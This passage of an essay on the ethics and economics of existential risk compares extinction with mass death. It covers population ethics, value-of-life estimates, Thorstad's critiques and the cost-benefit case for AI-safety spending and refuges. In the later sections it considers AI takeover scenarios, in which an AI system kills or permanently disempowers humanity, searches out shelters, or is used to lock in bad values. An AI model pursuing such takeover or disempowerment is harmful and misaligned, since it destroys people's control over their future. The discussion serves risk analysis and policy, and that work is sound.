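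Mass death comes very close to the ceiling of an 87.5% loss of consumption, which is reached at extinction. The formula x = 7p / (1 + 7p) gives the permanent loss of consumption, x, that would be as bad as the death of a share p of the population. A disaster that kills half the population is as bad as everyone permanently losing 78% of their consumption, and one that kills 90% is as bad as a loss of 86%.

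Martin and Pindyck note that their ceiling applies only to deaths, while lost consumption can be arbitrarily bad. If everyone permanently lost 90% of their consumption, that would be worse than extinction in their model. They use average American consumption of about $41,000 a year, which implies that life is no better than death at about $5,100 a year. Billions of people live on less than that and want to go on living. The ceiling is probably too low relative to poverty, and the satisfaction rule is a poor guide to very large losses of income. It is more reliable for small cuts in risk.

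### Probabilities that nobody can check

All of these calculations need a probability, and the most general objection to them is that nobody has a usable one. In 2024, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that estimates of the risk of extinction from AI are too unreliable to guide policy. Forecasters can sometimes use past frequencies, as they do with asteroids, whose craters we can count, or a well-tested theory. For extinction by AI they have neither, so they are left with personal judgement, which nobody can check because extinction hasn't happened.

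This seems right about extinction, and it applies to mass death too, though less completely, because plagues have killed many people before. Martin and Pindyck use the last century's record to assume that a pandemic happens every fifty years on average and kills about 4% of Americans. They get a 14% chance that at least one pandemic in the next twenty years kills 4% or more, and a 5% chance that one kills 8% or more. If we put larger death tolls into the same formula, the chance is about 3% for a pandemic that kills a tenth of the population and about 1 in 42 million for one that kills half.

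I give that last number almost no weight. No pandemic in the data killed anything like half a population, so the number depends on the choice of curve, and a different curve that fits the same record could make it thousands of times larger. The historical record is useful for disasters that kill a few percent of a population, but it stops being useful well below the five-ninths that Shulman and Thornley assume. For an AI takeover, there is no record at any mortality share.

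The median expert and the median superforecaster differ by a factor of about eight on the probability of AI-caused extinction by 2100, and by nearly as much, a factor of about six, on the probability of a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of people. But forecasting mass death is simpler in one respect, because forecasters don't have to judge whether the last survivors would die too.

Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that make sense across a wide range of risk estimates, and the $10 billion AI programme does fairly well by that standard. If we spread the superforecasters' 0.38% evenly over the years to 2100, the risk of extinction is about 0.05 percentage points per decade. On Shulman and Thornley's cautious inputs, the programme has to remove about a sixtieth of that risk to justify its cost. If the experts' 3% is spread the same way, it has to remove about 1/450 of the risk.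 Spending $100 billion a year is harder to defend, because it would have to cut the risk by about 0.045 percentage points, which is about nine-tenths of the superforecasters' risk for a decade.

A government that spends nothing because it refuses to use a probability is still acting as if the risk, or its power to reduce it, were below the break-even level. But there is good reason to be suspicious of programmes that pass by a small margin. If an official compares a hundred speculative programmes using noisy estimates, the ones that look best will tend to be those whose estimates are too high. A programme whose estimated benefits are 20 times its costs can survive that error, but one that passes at 1.6 times, like the whole package on cautious inputs, might not.

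### Rich lives and poor lives

Broome accepts willingness to pay as a guide to how much one person values different goods, but he objects to adding it up across people with different incomes without adjusting for how much good a dollar does each of them. He also rejects the defence, often made by government agencies, that the VSL puts a price on small risks and not on lives. He replies that a risk of death is bad only because death is bad, so anyone who values the risk has also valued the death. According to expected utility theory, the good done by removing a chance p of a death is p times the good done by preventing that death for certain. This is compatible with the first table in this section, where the payment per expected death falls as the risk grows. The good done is proportional to the risk removed, but the money people will give up is not, because each dollar matters more to them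 when they have fewer left.

For the same reason, money is a bad measure when people have different incomes. An extra dollar does more good for a poor person than for a rich one. In its 2023 estimate of the damage from carbon emissions, the US Environmental Protection Agency assumed that willingness to pay is proportional to a country's income per head, so one Swiss life counted about as much as 20 Bangladeshi lives. The agency said that this reflected what people would pay, not what their lives are worth. Broome replies that the agency then added up the figures to decide what to do, and so treated a Swiss death as about 20 times as bad as a Bangladeshi one.

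The agency's defence was the Kaldor–Hicks criterion, which economists proposed in 1939. A change passes if the winners could compensate the losers and still be better off, whether or not they actually pay. In Broome's example, a rich man in a castle dislikes the sight of a poor man's hovel at his gate, and would pay enough to make the poor man glad to move. Moving the poor man without paying him would pass the test, although it would seriously harm him and only slightly improve the rich man's view. Economists also showed, in 1941 and 1955, that the criterion and its repaired version can each produce circular rankings of two or three situations. Broome concludes that any judgement about a change with winners and losers has to compare their wellbeing openly.

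He suggests using a year of healthy life as the unit, assuming it is worth roughly the same to everyone, and adjusting the other values to fit. If a Bangladeshi's life counts for as much as an American's, a dollar taken from her in tax has to count for more than a dollar taken from an American. Otherwise, the calculation would lead governments to buy her more safety, and less of everything else, than she would want. An AI safety programme with a shared cost should therefore take most of its money from rich countries.

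Shulman and Thornley's main calculation mostly avoids the question of whether the value of a life should vary with income, because it counts only Americans, and American agencies already value all American lives equally. The answer matters a great deal for a worldwide count. America produces roughly a quarter of the world's output, so if the VSL is proportional to income, the worldwide loss is about four times the American loss. If every life counts as much as an American one, it is about 24 times the American loss.

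Whether a life's value depends on income also affects how much worse extinction looks than mass death. Suppose a famine kills the poorer five-ninths of humanity, who might earn a tenth of the world's income, while rich countries buy enough food to survive. Extinction is ten times as bad as this famine if a life's value is proportional to income, but 1.8 times as bad if all lives count the same.

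## What extinction adds to the loss beyond the deaths

If only deaths count, extinction is barely worse than a disaster that kills 99% of people. Many philosophers think it is worse by a far wider margin, because it also takes away everyone who would have lived later. Their argument has three premises:

1. Extinction prevents all future people from existing, while a catastrophe with survivors does not.
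2. If people who would have had good lives never exist, that is a loss.
3. The loss is vast, because so many people would have lived.

Parfit gave the argument its best-known form, and Nick Beckstead, Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord later developed it. In his 2013 version, Bostrom assumed that a billion people at a time would live on Earth for another billion years, each for a century, which makes 10 million billion future lives. Cutting the risk of extinction by one-millionth of a percentage point would then save 100 million of them on average. Bostrom called these assumptions conservative because they leave out space settlement and digital minds.

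The argument counts the future lives that extinction prevents as a loss beyond the deaths. That added loss disappears if never existing is not a loss, and it shrinks if fewer people would have lived than the argument assumes. If survivors of a catastrophe might never recover, the added loss is just as large, but mass death could cause it too.

### Whether never existing is a loss

On the total view, an outcome's value is the sum of the welfare of everyone who ever lives in it, so if a good life never happens, the loss is all the welfare it would have contained. One argument for this view is that most people agree that creating someone who will only suffer makes the world worse, and it seems arbitrary to deny that creating someone who will flourish makes it better. The best-known objection, from Parfit, is that the total view implies that a large enough population of people whose lives are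 barely worth living is better than billions of people with excellent lives. He called this the repugnant conclusion.

On a person-affecting view, an outcome is worse only if it is worse for someone who exists or will exist anyway. On this view, extinction is terrible only for the 8 billion people it kills, because people who never exist lose nothing. The earlier calculations already include this loss.

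This view has trouble with bad lives. Suppose 30 billion more people will be born if humanity survives, and one in a hundred will have a life worse than no life. If miserable lives count against an outcome and happy lives count for nothing, then preventing those 300 million miserable lives would be a benefit of extinction to weigh against the deaths, which hardly anyone believes. Defenders can reply that happy lives cancel out miserable ones without adding any value beyond that, but they then have to explain why happy lives would have value only as an offset.

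Broome identified a different problem in *Weighing Lives* (2004). Suppose a woman could have 40 good years, 70 good years or no life at all. If her existence makes no difference to how good the world is, the world without her is exactly as good as the world where she gets 40 years, and as the world where she gets 70. The two worlds that contain her must then be equally good, even though 70 years is better for her and worse for nobody.

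Critical-range views avoid this contradiction by setting a range of welfare levels. Adding a person above the range makes the world better, and adding one below it makes the world worse. Adding one inside the range makes the world neither better nor worse, but not exactly equally good either, so the comparison with the woman no longer holds.

On a critical-range view, how much worse extinction is than the deaths alone depends on where the range ends. Suppose 30 billion future people would each have 70 good years, and extinction would take 260 billion years of life from people now alive (32.5 years each for 8 billion people). If the range runs from 0 to 40 good years, each future life adds between 30 and 70 years of value, so extinction is between 4.5 and 9 times as bad as the deaths alone. But if the range runs from 0 to 100, a future life could add 70 years or subtract 30, and the total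 difference could be anywhere from 2,360 billion years in favour of survival to 640 billion against. The view then can't rank survival above extinction, even though extinction kills 8 billion people. Broome calls this kind of neutrality greedy, because it can cancel out losses that have nothing to do with creating people. To guide policy, a critical-range view needs a range that ends well below the value of an ordinary good life.

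The public seems undecided about whether the world gets better when a happy person comes into existence. Schubert and colleagues asked 183 Americans, and the average answer was 4.45 on a scale from 1 to 7, just above the midpoint. Those who agreed more strongly also tended to think extinction was worse, though the correlation was fairly weak (0.22).

### How many people would have lived

The philosopher David Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, accepts the total view for the sake of argument and disputes the numbers. He first objects that Bostrom's supposedly tiny cut in risk isn't tiny. To have even a 1 in 100 million chance of surviving the full billion years, humanity would have to bring the risk of extinction down to about 2 in a million per century and keep it there for ten million centuries. By comparison, Ord puts the existential risk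 this century at one in six.

Thorstad also objects that saving humanity from one danger is worth less if another is likely to destroy it soon afterwards. With a constant 20% risk of extinction per century, humanity would last about four more centuries on average, and Bostrom's figure of 10 million billion future lives falls to 4 billion.

Finally, far fewer people may be born than the Earth could support. Women now have about 2.3 children on average, down from more than 5 in 1965, and in most rich countries the figure has been below 2 for decades. Thorstad cites a projection by the economists Michael Geruso and Dean Spears that if the world settles at about 1.66 children per woman, only 20 to 30 billion more people will ever be born, even if no catastrophe wipes out humanity.

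The table compares these futures with the 260 billion years of life that people now alive would lose in an extinction. Future lives last 100 years in the first five rows, as Bostrom assumes, and 70 in the last.

| Assumption about the future | Future lives | Future years lost, compared with present people's |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion people for a billion years | 10 million billion | 4 million times |
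| The same, with a 0.1% extinction risk per century | 1 trillion | 400 times |
| The same, with a 1% risk | 100 billion | 40 times |
| The same, with a 20% risk | 4 billion | 1.5 times |
| 10 billion people, with a 20% risk | 40 billion | 15 times |
| Falling birth rates, no extinction risk | 20–30 billion | 5–8 times |

Thorstad's corrections reduce Bostrom's estimate by a factor of hundreds of thousands or millions, yet every row is still above 0.98, the level at which Parfit's answer becomes correct. On the total view, then, extinction is much worse than the deaths alone even if all of Thorstad's corrections are right. But with those corrections, it no longer follows that a minuscule cut in risk outweighs almost anything else a government or a charity could do. One commenter, in *There's a typo in the title of this post*, complained that Thorstad had found disputed assumptions about risk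 and population, not mistakes in moral mathematics. That seems a fair complaint about his title, but the assumptions still matter.

Another of Thorstad's papers, *High risk, low reward*, shows that a high risk of extinction doesn't make reducing it more valuable. Suppose the risk is the same in every century and a policy removes a tenth of this century's risk. If the risk is 20%, the policy adds 2 percentage points to the chance of survival, and surviving is worth five centuries of human life on average, so the gain is a tenth of a century. If the risk is 2%, the policy adds 0.2 points and surviving is worth fifty centuries, so the gain is the same. Even removing all of this century's risk would gain only one century.

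The result is very different if the danger is temporary. If the risk is 20% per century for two centuries and 0.01% per century after that, removing a tenth of this century's risk is worth 160 centuries. If the dangerous period lasts fifty centuries, the gain falls back to a tenth of a century. Thorstad sees little reason to expect a short period of danger followed by lasting safety. He doubts that humanity will grow wise enough, or that rich societies will spend enough on safety, to bring this about.

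His critics reply that a modest chance of lasting safety is enough. *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks*, a forum post, supposes a 10% chance that humanity can reach a state of almost no risk. In Thorstad's model, if there were a 10% chance that the danger ends after two centuries and a 90% chance that it never does, the same policy would be worth about 16 centuries, or 160 times his answer for constant risk. *Extinction risk and longtermism* adds that AI may not be a danger that returns every century. Either superintelligent AI is impossible, or humanity faces the transition to it once, and the risk may not persist if people survive it. A friendly system might also suppress the other dangers permanently.

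Thorstad leaves this possibility aside in a footnote, since it raises more questions about AI than he could settle in a paper. That is a large gap, because his critics rely on this possibility most. But a commenter on *Contra Thorstad* pointed out that relying on it adds an assumption. The original argument needed only dangerous technology and a lot of future people. The repaired one also needs a technology that can eliminate nearly all other risks, which people who don't believe in superintelligence have no reason to accept. *Contra Thorstad* also argues that a 0.01% chance of a future with 10^52 people would be decisive, but nobody can tell a 0.01% chance from one a million times smaller, and the conclusion depends on the difference.

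Discounting at the usual government rates would also give the far future almost no weight. One reason to discount money is that future people will probably be richer, so a dollar will matter less to them. That is no reason to think a happy life in 2400 is worth less than one today. The remaining reasons to discount are pure impatience, which Alexandrie and Eden set to zero, and the chance that nobody will be alive to benefit.

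Nicholas Stern's review of the economics of climate change assumed a 0.1% chance of human extinction each year. At that rate, humanity has about a 90% chance of surviving a century but less than 1 chance in 22,000 of surviving 10,000 years. *Extinction risk and longtermism* finds the 10,000-year figure much too low, partly because nobody knows the true rate. The economist Yew-Kwang Ng thinks Stern's rate is at least ten times too high. If Stern and Ng are equally likely to be right, and Ng's rate is 0.01%, the chance of surviving 10,000 years is about 18%, nearly all of it from the possibility that Ng is right. Averaging over different rates therefore gives the distant future much more weight than Stern's rate does.

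### When survivors may not rebuild

All the estimates so far assume that only extinction ends the future. Suppose instead that a catastrophe kills 99% of people and that the survivors rebuild with probability r. If they don't rebuild, the future is lost just as it would be in an extinction. With all present lives as the unit and F as the value of the future, the total view gives:

Loss from a 99% catastrophe = 0.99 + (1 − r) × F

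Loss from extinction = 1 + F

The table uses two of the futures above, one worth 8 times all present lives and one worth 400 times.

| Chance that survivors rebuild | Extinction ÷ 99% catastrophe, F = 8 | Extinction ÷ 99% catastrophe, F = 400 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 9.1 | 405 |
| 90% | 5.0 | 9.8 |
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| 10% | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 0% | 1.0 | 1.0 |

If survivors of a catastrophe that kills 99% of people are certain to recover, how much worse extinction is depends heavily on the size of the future. But even a 10% chance that they fail to recover cuts the larger ratio from 405 to under 10, because a 10% chance of losing a vast future is far worse in expectation than losing 99% of people now alive. If survivors have only a 10% chance of rebuilding, a longtermist should care almost as much about preventing the 99% catastrophe as about preventing extinction.

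Under these formulas, Parfit's answer that the step from 99% dead to everyone dead is the greater loss holds only if r, the chance of recovery, is above 0.5 + 0.49/F. That threshold is 56% when F is 8 and just over 50% when F is 400. If the survivors are more likely to fail than to rebuild, the step from no deaths to 99% dead is the greater loss, however long and good the future would have been.

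Rebuilding factories and cities may not be enough either. Alexandrie and Eden grant that social value grows with the number of good lives, and that nearly all of those lives lie in the far future. They then apply standard models of family size to a catastrophe. In one, which goes back to Thomas Malthus, land and other resources limit the population. After a disaster, each survivor has more land, families grow, and the population climbs back to its old limit. In another, couples follow social norms about how many children to have, so a population that falls by half stays half as large as it would have been.

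The third is the Barro–Becker model, which economists often use to study modern birth rates. In it, parents weigh the cost of children against other things they want. When a plague kills workers but leaves machines intact, wages rise, as they did after the Black Death. Richer parents can afford more children, but they also lose more pay when they take time off work, so births may fall further. In Alexandrie and Eden's version of the model, the population can permanently shrink by a larger share than the plague killed.

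A war that destroys people and factories in equal proportion doesn't change wages. If it kills half of humanity, the survivors have the same incomes and the same number of children as before, and in the norms and Barro–Becker models the population is forever half what it would have been without the war. Alexandrie, summarising the version published in 2025, adds that even the Malthusian model gives no recovery if natural resources are destroyed in the same proportion. On the total view, such a war loses half the future, so it is half as bad as extinction. Counting deaths gives the same ratio, so in this case extinction adds nothing beyond the deaths.

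These models are based on studies of how families behave over decades, and Alexandrie and Eden urge caution about how long the forces behind them will last. A small group that kept having large families could eventually repopulate the Earth. Thorstad reports that many demographers doubt this, because birth rates are falling quickly even among the groups that have the most children, and children don't always share their parents' ideas about family size. The projection of 20 to 30 billion future births depends on the same decline in birth rates. If birth rates stay below replacement, extinction would prevent fewer future lives, and recovery from a catastrophe that killed 99% of people would be harder.

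### How the public judges the last step

Schubert and colleagues' experiments fit this analysis better than they first seem to. They randomly assigned 1,251 British people to five groups. In the three groups already described, the share who found extinction uniquely bad (who judged the last step to be the greater) rose from 23% to 50% to 77% as the question said more about the future. But the two longer versions also mentioned recovery, the first as a possibility and the second as a certainty. Someone who cared a great deal about the future but doubted that survivors would recover could have given the common answer to the shortest version, and a different answer to a version that mentioned recovery.

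Two other groups of participants answered versions of the question that tested whether sympathy for the victims explains the common answer. In the group asked about zebras, 44% found extinction uniquely bad. In the group asked about a catastrophe that sterilised 80% or 100% of people without killing anyone, 47% did. In the American sample of 855, the figures were 35% for zebras and 29% for sterilisation, against 19% for the ordinary version, and the difference between sterilisation and the ordinary version could have been due to chance.

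The sterilisation question best isolates what extinction adds, because nobody dies early. Even so, more than half of the British group thought the step from no sterility to 80% was the greater one. They may have been counting the couples who couldn't have children, which is still a harm to people now alive.

The researchers repeated two versions of the question with 196 Oxford students. In the ordinary version, 37% found extinction uniquely bad, compared with 77% in the version that described a wonderful future. Among 71 people who ranked reducing existential risk as their most important cause, the figures were 86% and 95%. This group was small and recruited through a newsletter and social media groups on the subject, so its answers show what advocates believe but not why they became advocates.

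People who did better on a short test of resisting tempting wrong answers were more likely to find extinction uniquely bad, in both the British and American samples. Schubert and colleagues think this could mean that careful thought leads people towards Parfit's answer. It could also mean that people who enjoy puzzles are more comfortable with abstract arguments, right or wrong.

### Reasons that don't depend on creating people

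Extinction could be especially bad even if creating happy people has no value. In *Death and the Afterlife* (2013), the philosopher Samuel Scheffler asks readers to imagine that they will live out their normal lives, but that an asteroid will destroy the Earth thirty days after they die. He also considers the scenario of P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men*, in which everyone becomes infertile and humanity slowly dies out. Neither scenario shortens the reader's own life, yet Scheffler thinks much of what people do would come to seem pointless, including cancer research, political reform and perhaps even art. He concludes that much of the meaning in people's lives depends on others living after them.

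If Scheffler is right, the end of humanity harms people now alive in ways other than killing them, so a present-people count that includes only deaths is incomplete. This matters most for slow extinctions, in which people could spend decades in a world without a future. If an AI system killed everyone within a week, nobody would live through those decades, but there would still be a loss if how well a life goes depends partly on what happens after it ends. A scientist whose life's work is lost when humanity ends may have had a worse life than she thought, though she never finds out.

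Johann Frick argues in *On the Survival of Humanity* (2017) that humanity is worth preserving for its own sake because humans can reason, make art and act morally. People who value a species of tiger want it to survive, but they don't want as many tigers as possible. Similarly, someone can think it very important that humanity continues without thinking that each extra person makes the world better.

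Ord adds a reason based on the past. In the discussion of Shulman and Thornley's draft, he described a partnership between generations that goes back 10,000 generations, and wrote that this gives people reasons not to be the generation that breaks it. Each generation received knowledge, institutions and much else from those before it. Its members can't repay the dead, but they can pass on what they inherited.

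If a catastrophe leaves 80 million people who never rebuild an industrial society, the total view treats it as nearly the same as extinction. Frick's and Ord's reasons make extinction much worse than mass death even when recovery is unlikely, because the survivors can still reason, tell stories and raise children, and the chain of generations is unbroken. Thorstad's objections also don't weaken these reasons much, since they don't depend on trillions of future lives.

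The weakness of these arguments is that they don't quantify the loss. Thornley replied to Ord that a government can't use them to work out how much a programme must reduce the risk per billion dollars to be worth funding. This seems right, although the same is true of the arguments for protecting many other things that governments protect, such as historic buildings and endangered species.

Ordinary people seem to share some of these reasons. Coleman, Caviola and colleagues surveyed small samples in the United States and China for *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (2026). Between 66% and 70% said it would be bad if humans went extinct in the next 100 years, 21% to 27% said it would be neither good nor bad, and 7% to 9% said it would be good. The reasons people endorsed most strongly were the loss of all human progress, the failure of a duty to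 protect future generations, and the pain of those who died. Americans ranked reducing the risk of extinction sixth out of eight issues on average, below homelessness and law and order but above transport and car crashes.

### AI disasters that leave people alive

After an AI takeover, the survivors' chance of rebuilding would be close to zero, since the AI system would still be in charge. The same would be true if AI permanently disempowered humanity without killing anyone. The table applies the total view to four AI disasters, again counting the loss of all present lives as one unit. It assumes that humanity loses its whole future if it permanently loses control, and it uses a 1 in 50 chance, taken from Ord's estimates, that humanity never recovers from a nuclear war.

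| Disaster | Loss, F = 8 | Loss, F = 400 |
|---|---|---|
| AI kills everyone | 9 | 401 |
| AI takes control and kills half | 8.5 | 400.5 |
| AI takes control and kills nobody | 8 | 400 |
| AI error starts a nuclear war that kills five-ninths | 0.7 | 8.6 |

For a longtermist who accepts these assumptions, whether everyone dies matters far less than whether people keep control of their future. The nuclear war kills over half of humanity, more than the second takeover does, but on this view a takeover that kills nobody is at least ten times worse. A government that counts only deaths would rank the war as worse.

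The assumption that a permanent loss of control would destroy all the future's value is a strong one, though. On the total view, an outcome's value is its total welfare, so losing control matters only if it lowers that total. If AI systems ran the world and 10 billion people lived long, happy lives, most of the value of an Earthbound human future would survive. The loss would be a bigger future, beyond Earth, that people never got to choose. Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill, whose estimates Thorstad reviews, think the Earth might hold 10^14 future lives and the solar system 10^27. Someone who expects the larger number would regard a comfortable captivity on Earth as an almost total loss. People who value self-government for its own sake would call it a terrible loss on either number.

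The loss from extinction also depends on whether AI systems would have lives that matter. Thorstad leaves digital minds out of his estimates because it's unclear whether people could create them, whether they would, and what such lives would be worth. *Contra Thorstad* counts happy digital minds among the reasons the future could be so valuable. But if they would count when humans create them, the total view gives no reason to ignore them when AI systems create them. The roboticist Hans Moravec, in *Mind Children* (1988), was content to think of intelligent machines as humanity's descendants. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) describes the opposite possibility, a society full of technological marvels that benefit no one because nobody is conscious.

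Someone who holds the total view and is unsure between these two pictures should think extinction caused by AI is less bad than extinction caused by an asteroid. Suppose the future is worth 400 times all present lives, and she gives a 50% chance that AI successors would have lives as numerous and as good as those of the humans they replaced. On the scale above, the loss from the asteroid is 401 and the expected loss from the AI is 201. If she values humanity's survival for Frick's reasons instead, AI successors reduce the loss only if what makes humanity worth preserving can exist in something that isn't human.

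## Spending that only the value of future people justifies

A government that considers extinction a far greater loss than the deaths alone would still buy most of the same protection as one that counts only living Americans. Shulman and Thornley find three differences. A government that treated the non-existence of future generations as an overwhelming loss would pay for refuges and other pure longtermist goods, which do little for people now alive but improve humanity's long-term prospects. It would also buy protection that costs too much to pass an ordinary cost-benefit test. With a fixed budget, it would probably move some money from reducing the risk of nuclear war to reducing risks from AI and pandemics.

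Their examples of what such a government might do are drastic. It could pay researchers large salaries to stop working on risky technology. It could build self-sustaining colonies, perhaps deep underground, whose residents would have no contact with the outside world and would train to rebuild civilisation. To pay for this, it would raise consumption taxes and cut spending on things like Social Security, parks and sport.

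### Less for nuclear war, more for AI

Ord estimates the chance this century of a full-scale nuclear war at 5%, of an existential catastrophe caused by one at 0.1%, and of an existential catastrophe caused by AI at 10%. A programme that removed a tenth of the nuclear risk would make a war 0.5 percentage points less likely, and one that removed a tenth of the AI risk would make an AI catastrophe 1 point less likely. The table gives each programme's benefit as a percentage of the value of all present lives, assuming that the war would kill five-ninths of people and the AI catastrophe would kill everyone.

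| Value of the future, compared with all present lives | Nuclear programme | AI programme | AI ÷ nuclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.28 | 1 | 3.6 |
| 8 times | 0.36 | 9 | 25 |
| 400 times | 4.3 | 401 | 94 |

A government that counts only present people should choose the nuclear programme if it costs less than about a quarter as much as the AI programme. If the future is worth 400 times all present lives, the nuclear programme has to cost less than 1/94 as much. Assuming that an AI takeover kills half of people instead of everyone lowers the ratio for present people alone to 1.8 and barely changes the other two.

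Shulman and Thornley add that nuclear war also threatens the long-term future indirectly, because the survivors would be more vulnerable to other dangers and the war might change the kind of societies that go on to shape the future. If one in ten full-scale wars eventually destroyed humanity's long-term future, instead of Ord's one in fifty, the bottom ratio would fall from 94 to about 20.

The forum post *Is extinction risk mitigation uniquely cost-effective?* explains Alexandrie and Eden's method for analyzing this shift. If governments have already spread their money so that the last dollar spent on each danger saves the same number of present lives, a longtermist needs only one more number for each danger. That number is the share of the future the danger would destroy divided by the share of present people it would kill. For extinction, it is 1. For a war that kills five-ninths of people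 and has a 1 in 50 chance of ending the future, it is 0.036, so moving a dollar from preventing the war to preventing extinction protects about 28 times as much of the future. But in models where the population never recovers from such a war, the number for the war is also 1, and there is no reason to move the dollar.

### How much the extra money would achieve

Shulman and Thornley argue that a longtermist budget would reduce existential risk only slightly more than an ordinary one, because the best measures already pass a cost-benefit test and the extra money would go to worse ones. They also argue that many measures make each other less effective. In their example, there is a 10% chance this decade that an engineered pathogen infects more than 1,000 people, and a 10% chance that such an outbreak becomes an existential catastrophe, so the total risk is 1%. Safer research would halve the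 first chance, and a network that detects new pathogens early would halve the second. Either measure alone removes 0.5 percentage points of risk, but once one is in place, the other removes only 0.25.

The arithmetic is right, but it doesn't show that the second measure is a poor use of money. On the cautious inputs, a 0.25-percentage-point cut in the risk of extinction is worth $2.9 trillion to Americans alone, so the measure would pass an ordinary cost-benefit test if it cost less than that.

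For AI, some measures may reinforce each other instead. Suppose safety requires both a technique that works and its use by every leading developer, and each has an independent 50% chance. The chance of both is then 25%. Research that makes the technique certain to work raises that chance to 50%, and an agreement that then makes every developer use the technique raises the chance to 100%, so the second step does twice as much good as the first. The agreement may also be much more expensive, since research is cheap and restraint means that companies and countries give up revenue and useful products.

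A measure that fails a cost-benefit test can still remove a lot of risk. If a $5 trillion programme cut the risk of extinction from AI by 0.3 points, it would be worth only $3.5 trillion to Americans on the cautious inputs, so the government should reject it. Yet a 0.3-point cut is three times what Shulman and Thornley cautiously expect from their whole package. If the future is worth 8 times all present lives, the programme is worth about $32 trillion. It also passes without longtermism if each life is valued at $11.8 million and the discount rate is 3%, because the benefit to present people is then $8.7 trillion.

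How much a longtermist budget adds therefore depends on how quickly the returns to spending fall. In the comments on Lifland's *Prioritizing x-risks may require caring about future people* (2022), one analyst said that studies of AI safety had generally assumed logarithmic returns for about the first $3 billion, meaning each tenfold increase in spending removes the same amount of risk. The table extends that assumption far beyond $3 billion. Starting from $1 billion over ten years, each tenfold increase is assumed to remove 0.1 points of extinction risk. The table shows the budget at which the last dollar breaks even on the cautious inputs.

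| Value of the future, compared with all present lives | Best ten-year budget for AI safety | Risk removed |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $510 billion | 0.27 points |
| 8 times | $4.6 trillion | 0.37 points |
| 400 times | $204 trillion | 0.53 points |

The present-people budget buys about three-quarters of the risk reduction in the second row and half of the reduction in the third. The third budget is more than six years of American GDP, so no government could spend it. Shulman and Thornley's "almost as much" is too strong on these assumptions, but a government that ignored future people would still get most of the risk reduction it could realistically buy. If each tenfold increase in spending removed only 0.01 points, the present-people budget would buy just under two-thirds of the second row's reduction instead of three-quarters.

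### Refuges and $5 a year

A refuge is a large, well-stocked shelter whose occupants could survive a catastrophe and rebuild afterwards. It is a poor way to save present lives. If a refuge held 10,000 people and had a 1% chance of being needed in the next decade, it would save 100 lives on average, worth $700 million at $7 million each. A longtermist would value it for the future its occupants could make possible. If that future is worth 8 times all present lives, a $16.5 billion refuge programme would need about a 1 in 570,000 chance of preventing its loss to justify the cost.

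Refuges could still pass a cost-benefit test if enough citizens wanted them. The legal scholars Eric Posner and Cass Sunstein argue that people are worse off when a policy violates their moral commitments, such as a concern for wilderness or future generations, so governments should count what people would pay to uphold those commitments. Shulman and Thornley call this altruistic willingness to pay. US law has precedents for counting it. The Department of Justice considered what people who don't use wheelchairs would pay to make buildings accessible to people who do, and noted that pennies from each of them would be enough to justify its rule. In 1989, an appeals court struck down a government method of measuring environmental damage because it left out the value people place on wilderness they may never visit.

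If Americans would pay an average of $5 a year for refuges, the government could spend $1.65 billion a year on them. Shulman and Thornley say this is enough to build extensive refuges, though they don't estimate how much a refuge would cost.

One objection to counting altruism is that people who care about others' benefits also care about others' costs, and the two cancel out. Shulman and Thornley reply that future generations won't pay for the refuges, so they have no costs to subtract. Another objection is that people who want refuges could donate to a charity that builds them. But many people will contribute only if others do too, and taxes can guarantee that others contribute.

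The $5 is only an illustration, and a reliable estimate would be hard to get because people's survey answers often don't rise in proportion to the size of a benefit. Someone who says they would pay $5 for a refuge with a 1 in 1,000 chance of saving humanity might also say $5 for one with a 1 in 1,000,000 chance. Americans in Coleman and colleagues' survey ranked reducing extinction risk sixth out of eight issues. Shulman and Thornley hope longtermists can persuade people to pay more, as environmentalists did over about six decades.

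Five dollars a year from each American would pay for very little beyond refuges. The $400 billion package costs each American about $120 a year. For the $5 trillion AI programme to pass a cost-benefit test on the cautious inputs, each American would have to contribute about $450 a year for ten years out of concern for future generations, on top of what the programme is worth to them personally.

### Whether a refuge would help against AI

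Refuges work best against dangers that pass. Pandemics end and the smoke from a nuclear war eventually clears, so people with enough food and clean air could wait inside until it was safe to leave. After an AI takeover, the AI system would still be there. If it was trying to kill everyone, it would have a strong reason to look for the shelters, and a site that houses thousands of people is hard to hide. If it overheated the planet by expanding industry, the occupants would have nowhere habitable to return to. If it spared people, they wouldn't need a refuge to survive, and living in one wouldn't give them back control.

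A commenter on Scott Alexander's *"Long-termism" vs. "existential risk"* (2022) valued longtermism partly because it focuses attention on saving the last few people, but thought this mattered much more for pandemics than for AI.

Refuges could help in some disasters that involve AI. If terrorists used an AI system to design a pathogen, a refuge could protect people as it would in any other pandemic. A refuge might also help if an AI system attacked and people defeated it after heavy losses. But on Ord's figures, AI accounts for about three-quarters of the existential risk from AI, engineered pandemics and nuclear war combined, and refuges mostly help with the other two.

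Reducing AI risk may require a different kind of pure longtermist good. In a reply to Alexander, MacAskill worries that people could make AI systems do what they want and then use them to lock in bad values permanently. He thinks a large share of the future's expected value is lost this way. Most of the victims would be people not yet born, so a government that counted only present deaths would spend nothing to prevent it.

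### What a democracy would accept

Shulman and Thornley call a strong longtermist policy democratically unacceptable, meaning that a democratic government could not adopt and maintain it. Most citizens have limited concern for future generations, so a government that imposed extreme burdens for their sake would lose its support. They want longtermists to commit, even in private, to asking governments only for policies that pass a cost-benefit test that includes altruistic willingness to pay, and to keep to this even after governments have funded everything that passes. Otherwise, people may shut longtermists out of policy altogether, for fear that they would use power to impose burdens on the public.

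Ord disagreed in the discussion of their 2023 draft. He argued that voters elect representatives to act on their ideals as well as their interests, and that people often admire leaders most for seeing what the public hadn't yet seen, as with the ending of slavery. He thought the real problem with extreme policies was feasibility, so "infeasible" would be a better word. He also doubted that any serious advocate wanted governments to ignore feasibility.

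Thornley accepted that advocacy for future people is legitimate, and that longtermist arguments can help win support for measures that pass the test. But he thought it would be wrong and impractical for a government to spend far more than its citizens are willing to pay. Ord agreed about extreme cases, such as halving incomes to cut the risk by 1 in 1,000,000. He pointed out, though, that a government that spends $10 million to save a tenth of a statistical life is wasteful, not undemocratic. Thornley agreed, and said his objection applies to policies that exceed willingness to pay by both a large factor and a large amount of money.

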